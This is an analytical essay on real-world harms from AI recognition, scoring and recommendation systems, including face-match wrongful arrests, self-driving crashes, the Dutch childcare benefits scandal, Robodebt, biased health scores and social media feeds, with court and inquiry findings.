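This software makes only one false match in 100,000 comparisons, yet about 96% of the people it names are innocent. Ranking the candidates by score helps, but even if the culprit came first every time the software found him, the top candidate would be the culprit in only 45% of searches, because the software would miss him in the other 55%. A larger gallery produces more false candidates. According to the ACLU, a Florida police database called FACES held over 38.5 million images in 2022. At the same error rate, searching it would return about 385 false candidates.

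Police can raise the score that a face needs to get on the list, but then the software misses more culprits. A blurred or badly lit probe image makes both false matches and misses more likely. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler's account of the known cases for the ACLU, cites several studies that found higher false match rates for people of colour, women, the young and the elderly.

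Face recognition does much better in other settings. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* describes a police trial that scanned 1.38 million faces, raised 292 alerts and led to 122 arrests. Nine alerts were wrong. For passers-by, that is a false alarm rate of 0.00065% per face scanned, but officers deciding how far to trust an alert need the rate per alert, which was 3.08%. Cameras that scan crowds usually compare each face with a fairly short list of wanted people, so chance matches are less likely than in a search of a gallery of millions.

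### Why a witness may repeat the error

Showing a witness a photo lineup is not an independent check on the software, because the software picked the candidate for his resemblance to the culprit. Police then choose the other photos, the "fillers", for their resemblance to the candidate. The ACLU argues that an innocent candidate will therefore nearly always look more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup.

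A lineup identification can be much weaker evidence when the suspect is a lookalike. The candidate in the example above had a 4% chance of being guilty, or odds of 0.45 to 10. If a witness picks the real culprit from a lineup 80% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, being picked multiplies those odds by eight and raises the chance of guilt to about 26%. But the witness might pick an innocent lookalike 60% of the time. The odds then rise by only a third, and the chance of guilt is still below 6%. A judge who reads that the software and a witness identified the same man may not realise that the witness has added almost no evidence.

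Dillon's case shows how several checks can fail in a row. In November 2023 a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) gives Dillon's side of what followed. An officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen, and the photos showed the suspect's face partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A sergeant in the sheriff's office ran a face search and reported a "93% match" with Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away. Dillon's lawyers believe the sergeant did not say how many other candidates the search had returned.

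The investigator phoned Dillon, who said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The restaurant's manager, who had described the suspect as a regular customer, picked Dillon's photo from a set of six and wrote that she was 100% sure. Nobody showed the photos to the girl. Number-plate cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.

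More than six months later the investigator applied for a warrant, citing the match and the lineup. According to the complaint, he left out Dillon's denial, the plate search and the manager's remark about a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant the next day. Police arrested Dillon at home in August 2024 and held him overnight. He had to pledge the title to his truck to get bail. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

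No court has ruled on these allegations, and the police dispute part of the story. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that police say the match was not the only reason for the arrest, because two witnesses had picked Dillon's photo. The complaint describes only one such witness. A second would add little evidence if both picked Dillon because he looked like the suspect.

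Three police departments relied on a single face recognition match to Kimberlee Williams. According to Yu and Wessler, a bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraud suspect to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and sent back Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that facial recognition software had identified her. He told police in two other counties only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. Detectives compared the photos, thought the two women looked alike, and obtained warrants without checking whether Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, could have been in Maryland.

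In June 2021 Williams joined her daughter on a food delivery to a military base in Oklahoma, where guards found the warrants during an identity check. She spent six months in jail in Oklahoma and Maryland before prosecutors dropped the last charges. The jail released her in December, far from home and without a phone or money. She lost her job.

### How many wrongful arrests are known?

In April 2026 the ACLU knew of 14 wrongful arrests in the United States, and by June it knew of 15. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, who is on neither list, so the total is at least 16. The table lists some of the cases where the time in custody is public. The details for Angela Lipps come from TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), and those for the others come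 mainly from the ACLU.

| Person | Police force that sought the arrest | Time in custody | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | 10 days | Sued for malicious prosecution |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit | 3 days | Charges dropped |
| Robert Williams | Detroit | About 30 hours | Settlement that changed police rules |
| Kimberlee Williams | Three counties in Maryland | 6 months | Charges dropped |
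| Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Beach, Florida | Overnight | Charges dropped; lawsuit under way |
| Angela Lipps | Fargo, North Dakota | 6 months | Suing for $10 million |
| Jalil Richardson | Jacksonville, Florida | Nearly 3 months | Charges dropped |

Sixteen known cases are few for a technology that police use widely. FACES alone handled more than 8,000 searches a month, according to the original Dillon complaint. But the known total is a minimum, and cases can take years to come to light. Kimberlee Williams's case became public almost five years after her arrest, and the police had not told the court that they relied on a face search. Someone who pleads guilty to a minor charge may never find out that software first suggested their name.

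Some of these errors should have been obvious. Yu and Wessler note that Michael Oliver had tattoos covering his arms, unlike the man in the picture, and that Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) reports that a Washington Post investigation of the eight cases then known found that some officers treated the software's suggestions as facts. Seven of those eight people were Black.

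### A bag of crisps

Weapons detectors work on the same principle as face search, but look for a type of object instead of a particular person. Software scans footage from a school's security cameras and raises an alert when something resembles a gun. In October 2025, such a system at a high school near Baltimore flagged a student's bag of crisps, and armed police handcuffed him.

Jiao and colleagues blame the seriousness of the incident on the procedure for responding to alerts. They call the software's mistake ordinary and list the lack of a human confirmation step as a contributing failure. However, the school's principal wrote to families that the district's security team had reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon, but that she reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called for support. If she was right, a person did check the alert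 and correctly cancelled it, and the police came anyway because the result did not reach everyone who needed it.

False alarms will outnumber real ones in almost any school because guns are rare there. If cameras at 100 schools each raised one false alert a month, and a real gun appeared on camera at one of those schools once a year, only about one alert in 1,200 would be real. Sending armed officers to every alert would expose many students to what happened near Baltimore, and officers used to false alarms might respond too slowly to the real gun.

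### Vehicles that misread the road

A self-driving car's software classifies each object on the road, predicts where it will go, and steers or brakes accordingly, without anyone checking the classifications first.

The best-known failure is from March 2018, when a test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then repeatedly switched between labelling her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the car's path. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing the road outside marked crossings.

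The software detected an imminent crash 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, so that false alarms would not make the car brake hard. Uber had also switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Investigators named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

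Regulators have since found similar problems in cars on sale to the public. In April 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) finished an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and keeps its distance from other cars while the driver remains responsible. The agency reviewed 956 crashes and identified at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. It concluded that drivers expected the system to do more than it could. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system after four crashes in poor visibility, such as sun glare or fog, one of which killed a pedestrian.

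Software that mislabels a crash can also make it worse. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard but still ran over her. According to Cruise's recall notice to NHTSA, the software then classified the collision as a side impact, which the car was designed to respond to by pulling over. It drove on towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month. Two years later Waymo, another robotaxi operator, recalled its driving software after its cars had passed school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing.

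Short reports often leave it unclear whether the perception software was at fault. Atherton lists a robotaxi that struck two pedestrians in the Chinese city of Zhuzhou in December 2025 and a Waymo car that drove into a flooded road in San Antonio in April 2026. In both cases the car may have misidentified what was in front of it, or identified it correctly and chosen the wrong response. The cause is clearer for a delivery robot that hit a bus shelter in Chicago, because it reportedly failed to detect the glass.

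### An allegation about a military strike

The most serious case on Atherton's list is a deadly US strike on a primary school in Iran on 28 February 2026. The list presents the strike as fact, but the entry's title describes an AI targeting system only as "purportedly" and "reportedly" involved, and Atherton groups the case with "military targeting allegations".

Even if a targeting system played a part, it may not have misidentified the school. The software might have labelled the building as a military site, which would be a recognition error. It might instead have passed on an out-of-date record that people had entered years before, or ranked a real military target nearby that the weapon then missed. Unless investigators establish which of these happened, the strike should not count as evidence about recognition systems. The same list includes a clearer recognition error connected with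 the strike, in which the chatbots Gemini and Grok reportedly told users that a genuine photo of the graveyard for the school's victims came from an unrelated disaster.

### Is the procedure to blame?

People in the biometrics industry often blame these failures on procedure rather than the technology. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames police who treat candidates as grounds for arrest instead of as leads. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), British inspectors similarly found that some investigators did not know that search results were intelligence and not evidence, and that some users submitted blurred pictures or pictures of several people. But the inspectors also found that the software was more likely to wrongly flag people from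 ethnic minorities.

Much of the reply is right. A list of ten lookalikes need not hurt anyone if an officer checks where each of them was on the day of the crime, and a phone call to Williams's family might have spared her six months in jail. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky took a similar view when he allowed Osorio's lawsuit against a detective to proceed. According to ID Tech, the judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

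Good written rules have not been enough, however. Jacksonville Beach already had a policy that search results were "strictly investigative leads", and Osorio's lawyers describe a similar one at the department that arrested him. The software also makes the procedure harder to follow, because it picks out innocent people who look like the culprit, whom officers and witnesses are likely to mistake for him. Better software would pick out fewer of them, so the harm comes from both the model and the procedure.

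More importantly, the reply does not support the claim that systems that only label are inherently safer. If the procedure determines whether a match leads to a useful clue or to six months in jail, then the danger comes from how people use the match. The same kind of software can sort holiday photos by person with little risk. Blaming the procedure therefore means accepting that much of the risk depends on use, which contradicts the claim.

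Labels are not safer than generated content just because somebody often has to act on them before they do harm. The same is often true of generated content. For example, a chatbot's invented legal citation does little damage until a lawyer puts it in a court filing. It would be inconsistent to excuse recognition systems because officers misused the output while blaming generative systems when lawyers do the same. In self-driving cars, nobody has to act on the labels because the software does so itself.

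Under the settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit police can no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a photo lineup, and Indiana has passed a similar law. Such a rule would have prevented the Dillon warrant as the complaint describes it, but perhaps not the Williams warrants, because the detectives in that case relied on their own comparison of the photos.

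## How do scoring systems harm many people at once?

A false face match usually endangers one person, but a scoring system applies the same method to everyone in a caseload, so a mistake in the method can affect all of them before anyone notices. The largest documented harms from software that only scores or labels occurred when governments used it to find benefit claimants who supposedly owed them money.

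### From old records to a suspended payment

Developers train a machine-learning model on records of past cases, such as old benefit applications, to predict a chosen outcome, called the target variable. The model then scores each new case. The organisation using the model sets a threshold, and a score above it leads to a consequence, such as an inspection or a suspended payment.

A scoring system can go wrong at several points. Its records may show whom officials investigated rather than who broke the rules. The outcome it predicts may be only loosely related to what the organisation cares about. A low threshold can flag thousands of innocent people, who may face consequences before anyone looks at their cases.

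People make such errors too, but they seldom all make the same one at once. Suppose 100 caseworkers each handle 1,000 files a year, and one misunderstands the rules for seasonal work. The mistake can affect at most 1,000 files a year, and colleagues who decide similar cases differently may expose it. If the same misunderstanding is in software that handles all 100,000 files, similar claimants all get the same wrong answer, so no conflicting decisions expose the error.

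### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities pay parents part of their childcare costs in advance and calculate the exact amount later. In 2013 they began using a "risk classification model" to look for incorrect applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) uses government documents to reconstruct how it worked. The developers derived several dozen risk factors by comparing old applications that officials had judged correct with ones they had judged incorrect. Each factor that fitted a new application added points to its score. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who could not see why they had scored high. Meanwhile the authorities suspended those parents' payments.

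One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The government told Amnesty that this did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor, but applicants without Dutch citizenship got a higher score for that reason alone. The target variable was also a poor stand-in for fraud, because even a missing signature could make an application incorrect.

The consequences depended on rules separate from the model. The authorities could reclaim everything a family had received, which could be tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a late contribution to the childcare costs. If they labelled a parent a fraudster and wanted more than €3,000 back, they also recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments. The authorities had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection, which gave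 them a reason to keep reclaiming benefits. Families lost their homes, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

By the end of 2025 the Dutch state had recognised 43,753 parents as victims and spent about €6.9 billion on the recovery operation, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of official answers to questions from the lower house. It expects to spend up to €11.6 billion in total. The recovery operation has also made mistakes. About a third of the recognised victims, 14,805 parents, failed a quick first check and gained recognition only after a full review. The AI Incident Database lists the whole scandal as a single entry.

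Those 43,753 people are not all victims of the model, because officials also searched their databases for people of particular nationalities. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, for example, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. Amnesty also lists harsh laws, obstructed investigations and ignored warnings among the causes of the harm. But the model did select people for suspicion partly by citizenship, and being selected was enough to stop their payments.

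### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 and used much simpler arithmetic. Benefits there depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but tax office records often showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, sometimes a whole year. The scheme divided this amount evenly across the fortnights. For example, a worker might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose the job, and claim benefits for the other half. The scheme would average the A$26,000 total to A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits started to shrink once income rose above A$200 a fortnight, it would calculate an overpayment in all 13 fortnights on benefits, even though the worker earned nothing then and declared everything truthfully.

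The official inquiry's report, reproduced in part in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), explains how automation changed debt checks. Officials had compared tax and benefit records for years, but treated a mismatch only as a reason to open a file. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the claimant and, if necessary, the employer. Robodebt set out to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, roughly 14 times as many as the old process would have covered. Claimants now had to disprove the debt themselves, online, for periods up to five years back, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The department deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of its letters, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. The scheme then applied income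 averaging to many of those who did not.

*Accountability and justice*, the report of an Australian Senate inquiry, estimates that the robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and pursued 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The scheme ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, a first settlement distributed about A$112 million in 2022, and the court approved another A$475 million in compensation in June 2026. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, and reports that some victims went without food and others took their own lives. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) allows people to claim if a false debt "materially contributed to" the death of someone close to them, though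 the government admits no liability.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency used a $52 million computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to look for fraud. According to claimants' lawsuits, MiDAS looked for mismatches between claimants' and employers' records, spread quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks as Robodebt did with fortnights, and sent a questionnaire to anyone with a mismatch. Claimants who did not reply in time could be accused of fraud. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the system imposed large fines automatically, and that the state later acknowledged nobody had double-checked its conclusions.

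Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that the agency wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015. It garnished wages and seized tax refunds, and some people lost their homes or went bankrupt. When lawyers asked for the evidence behind the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could produce any.

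Sources give two error rates for Michigan's unemployment fraud accusations. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that an initial state review found 93% of the cases wrong. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives the state auditor's figure of 92%, which covers only appeals, 8% of which ended with a finding of fraud. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the auditor's figure can overstate the error rate across all cases. The auditor also found that the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so many of them could not appeal in time.

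The state agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022, after the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that victims could claim money damages. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, only people who had assets seized on or after 9 March 2015 qualified, and about 8,100 people were on the list of eligible claimants. Most of the 40,000 therefore got nothing from the settlement, though the state separately refunded money it had taken.

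### Only one of the three clearly used machine learning

The Dutch model learned its risk factors from past cases, but Robodebt did not use machine learning. Anton van den Hengel, who directs the Centre for Augmented Reasoning (2023) in Adelaide, said that it involved "no AI used at all" and blamed ordinary human decisions that a computer applied at scale. MiDAS also seems to have made its accusations by fixed rules, although many news reports call it AI. The distinction matters legally because the EU's AI Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

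So Robodebt and probably MiDAS aren't evidence about whether machine learning is dangerous, and counting their victims as AI harms inflates the total. They are still relevant to the claim that judgments are inherently safer than new content, because that claim is about what a system outputs. Both systems had only a few possible outputs, such as "debt" or "no debt", and their engineers could read every rule. If having few possible outputs made a system safe, these two should have been among the safest.

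The Dutch case is direct evidence about a learned score, but it is weaker evidence about how much harm the score did, because the rules for reclaiming money would have ruined families however they were selected. Ending the automatic suspensions and the €3,000 rule while keeping the model would probably have prevented more of the harm than removing only the model, though it would not have prevented the discrimination.

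### Predicting cost instead of need

An accurate model can also do harm if it predicts the wrong thing. The best-documented example is ImpactPro, the score that predicted patients' healthcare costs instead of their needs. American hospitals and insurers used it to choose patients for extra care, such as more nursing support and easier appointments. By industry estimates, scores like it covered about 200 million people a year.

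Suppose one patient needs $10,000 of care and gets all of it, while another needs $12,000 but gets only $9,000 worth because of cost, distance or distrust of doctors. A model that predicts their spending perfectly will rank the sicker patient lower, and more data will not help, because the prediction is already right.

Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, compared scores with medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The model did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically for the programme, and at that threshold Black patients had 26% more chronic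 illnesses than white patients.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified. The researchers then simulated a correction, replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. This raised the share to 46.5%. That figure measures the gap, not what a new model would achieve, because the simulation used illnesses that a model would have to predict. When the researchers trained models on the same data, 14.1% of the highest-risk group were Black if the model predicted cost, and 26.7% if it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

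The researchers also worked with the company that made the score. A version that still scored patients, but used a target combining health and cost, reduced the bias by 84%, measured in excess chronic conditions among Black patients.

### The sepsis score outside its maker's test

Epic's sepsis tool failed in a more ordinary way, by predicting its target much less accurately than the company had claimed. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) found the AUC of 0.63 using data from 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the tool raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

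The study measured detection and did not show that anyone died because of the tool. Doctors and nurses were still watching the patients, so a missed alert had no automatic consequence, unlike a Robodebt letter. Staff probably waste time on false alarms and learn to ignore them, but that harm is hard to trace to any one patient.

Epic reworked the tool in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it. A 2024 study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, suggests that the lack of local training was only part of the problem. The tool's AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The tool did best once doctors already suspected sepsis and so had less need of it.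 Other tools have had better results. A 2022 study of a sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins University found that patients were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed its alert within three hours, though the study was not a randomised trial. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised its first AI diagnostic tool for sepsis.

### Newer cases in welfare, insurance and hiring

Dutch authorities have continued to use risk scores. DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports the data protection authority's view that "very little has changed" since the inquiry into the childcare scandal. The authority said the student finance agency had used a discriminatory algorithm to find grant fraud. The government later set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students. In Britain, an internal assessment that became public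 in December 2024 found that a machine-learning tool for checking claims for advance payments selected people unevenly by age, disability and nationality. The welfare department replied that a person always makes the final decision.

That defence may be weaker now. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Lawyers for the Dutch state have since advised that the tax authorities' automated risk selection is probably automated decision-making too.

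The insurance cases are mostly still allegations. Families of patients covered by UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, say it used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients should need nursing care, then cut off care based on those estimates. They claim that more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. As in Michigan, a rate based on appeals may be misleading, particularly because very few patients appeal. UnitedHealth says the program guides staff and does not decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge let the families' contract claims proceed and dismissed others, without ruling on whether the program was at fault.

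The largest hiring case concerns Workday, whose software many employers use to process applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that every employer turned him down. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. The company denies discriminating, and neither ruling decided whether it did.

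If Mobley is right, the harm would come partly from many employers using the same supplier. Suppose ten employers each have a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If all ten use an identical score, the chance is 50%. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced manager can apply elsewhere, but doing so is less likely to help if other employers use the same score.

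Atherton lists two more employment allegations from 2026. One is that Meta's AI-assisted layoffs fell disproportionately on employees on protected leave. The other is that Eightfold AI, a recruitment software company, secretly scored job applicants. Applicants who sued Eightfold in January argue that its reports on them are covered by US credit reporting law, which would entitle them to know about the reports and dispute errors. The company denies wrongdoing. The applicants object mainly to the secrecy, and that complaint could succeed even if every score were accurate.

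### Are human decisions any better?

People also discriminate and make mistakes, so a fair test compares a score with the practice it replaces. Van den Hengel adds that scores are easier to inspect than people. The Australian Parliament's *Automated decision-making* records him telling a Senate committee that "you can ask a machine how biased it is", whereas people give unreliable answers. A research centre on automated decisions replied that attempts to control bias only in the output had not yet proved effective.

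Evidence supports both. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the bias in the health score, find its cause and test a remedy, which would have been much harder with thousands of doctors' private judgments. Amsterdam had less success. *MIT Technology Review*, working with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reported in 2025 that the city had built a model to select welfare applications for investigation, tested it for bias and corrected it. The first version wrongly flagged too many people without Dutch nationality. In a pilot with real applications, the corrected version wrongly flagged too many Dutch people and women, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city cancelled the project. The audit protected applicants only because officials had run a trial and were willing to stop.

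An organisation can also prevent outsiders from auditing a system that could be audited. For years, Dutch parents, journalists and members of parliament could not find out how the risk model worked. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, and that it consider giving a public body the power to audit them.

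How human decisions compare with automated ones varies by case. In Australia the older practice was better, because officials checked with claimants and employers before raising a debt. In Michigan, people did better than the software but still did poorly. According to a later state review, reported by IEEE Spectrum in 2018, 44% of fraud findings with some human involvement were wrong.

Hiring at an American retail chain is an example in the other direction. In *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, David Autor and David Scarborough (2008) studied the chain's 1,363 stores as they switched from informal screening by managers to a computerised personality test that scored each applicant. New employees stayed in the job at least 10% longer, which the researchers used as a measure of productivity. Minority applicants scored lower on average, but the stores hired about as many of them as before,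 probably because managers had already been screening for similar traits. The test was a questionnaire with a fixed scoring method, so it is no better evidence about modern machine learning than Robodebt is. Staying longer also measures success for the employer and gives little evidence about the people the test turned away.

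## How much harm can be traced to recommendation systems?

A social media feed makes hundreds of small decisions for the same person every day, and hardly any of them matters on its own, whereas a welfare score or hiring test contributes to one decision that a person can at least try to contest. Courts, coroners and researchers have tried to work out the combined effect of a feed's decisions, but their findings are less certain than in the cases of false arrests and false debts.

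### How a feed ranks posts

The code that Twitter published in 2023, shortly before it became X, shows how a large feed works. A fairly crude program first collected about 1,500 candidate posts from the hundreds of millions available, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A neural network then estimated how likely the user was to like each candidate, reply to it, report it and so on. The system multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results:

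score = w₁ × p(like) + w₂ × p(reply) + w₃ × p(report) + …

Finally, it re-ranked the list using simpler rules, for example to remove blocked accounts and avoid showing too many posts in a row by the same author.

Engineers choose the weights. Twitter's were 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report, so a 1% chance of a reply counted as much as a 27% chance of a like. Here is an invented example that uses only likes and replies and always counts a like as 1.

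| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 30% | 2% | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| A news report | 15% | 4% | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| An insult to a political party | 8% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.58 |

Raising one weight moves the insult from last place to first, even though the posts, the user and the accuracy of the predictions stay the same. People often reply to things that annoy them, so a reply doesn't reliably show that they were glad to see the post. ImpactPro had a similar problem, since it predicted costs well when hospitals wanted to know about illness.

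In 2017, Facebook began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes when ranking posts, according to internal documents that the Washington Post reported on in 2021. Its researchers found that posts with many angry faces were unusually likely to contain misinformation or abuse. When Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to zero in 2020, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were about as active as before.

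### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Hateful posts about the Rohingya had circulated for years on Facebook, which for many people in the country was the whole internet. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hate and had responded slowly and ineffectively. The mission did not try to separate the effect of Facebook's ranking from the effect of the posts themselves. It called for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence.

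Amnesty International went further in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), concluding that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified anti-Rohingya content and that Meta, Facebook's owner, had substantially contributed to the abuses. Much of its evidence came from leaked company documents. In one, from August 2019, staff wrote that they had "compelling evidence" that recommendations and optimising for engagement helped hate speech and misinformation to flourish. Another concerned a video of Wirathu, a monk known for preaching against the Rohingya. More than 70% of its views came from Facebook suggesting it to people who had played a different video.

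The 70% figure is good evidence of how people came across the video, and such figures rarely become public. It cannot show how many of those viewers would have found the video anyway, or whether any of them hurt someone because of it. The army also ran its own covert propaganda on Facebook, and soldiers carried out most of the attacks. The documents are strong evidence that the recommender spread hatred, but how much of the violence would have happened without it is unknown.

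### Molly Russell

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. In the last six months of her life she saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram. About 2,100 of them, or nearly 12 a day, concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. Pinterest, an image-sharing site, had emailed her suggested pictures about depression.

In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, found that Molly Russell had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". He found that the content had contributed to her death more than minimally, and that algorithms had led to binges of images, videos and text, some of which she had not asked for.

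A coroner in England cannot decide who is legally liable, and Walker did not have to say how likely she was to have died without the feed. His finding does address the common defence that recommenders only pass on what other people have made. One sad post would probably have done her little harm, but the algorithms selected many, and the quantity was a large part of what worried him. Her own saves and likes also influenced what the algorithms selected, so the sequence of posts came from her choices as well as from the software.

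### American lawsuits over feeds and minors

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects American platforms from liability for what their users post, and courts disagree about whether it also covers choosing which posts to show. In 2024 a federal appeals court let a mother sue TikTok over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, who had attempted a "blackout challenge" after the app recommended a video of it. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech. In 2025 another appeals court rejected a lawsuit alleging that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston, because it considered arranging posts part of publishing them.

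The lawyers in the recent cases about minors avoided this problem by challenging features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that a Los Angeles jury decided the first of these cases in March 2026. The jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. She won $3 million in damages and another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and Google said YouTube would too.

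The verdict is only indirect evidence about ranking, because infinite scroll determines how long a feed lasts rather than which posts it contains. Still, people would soon get bored of an endless feed if its posts were poorly chosen.

A New Mexico ruling concerns recommendation more directly. A jury there imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for 75,000 violations of state consumer law. According to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026), a judge then found in August that Meta had created a public nuisance. He listed content recommendations, endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications among the features Meta had deliberately used to keep teenagers on its platforms. He found that these features contributed to higher rates of depression, self-harm, eating disorders and suicide risk, and ordered Meta to pay $567 million for prevention and treatment. Meta said it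 would appeal. Even in this case, the judge considered the four features together and did not say how much harm came from recommendations.

Later that month, less than ten days into another trial, Meta settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, put the cost at up to $17.1 billion, $12 billion of it guaranteed. Most of the rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar terms. Teenagers will be able to switch to a chronological feed without personalisation, which EU law already requires the largest platforms to offer, but infinite scroll stays. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. A separate agreement with Texas brings the potential total to about $18 billion, according to *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), an analysis by the American think tank AEI.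 These sums reflect what Meta would pay to avoid further trials, so they are not an estimate of the damage.

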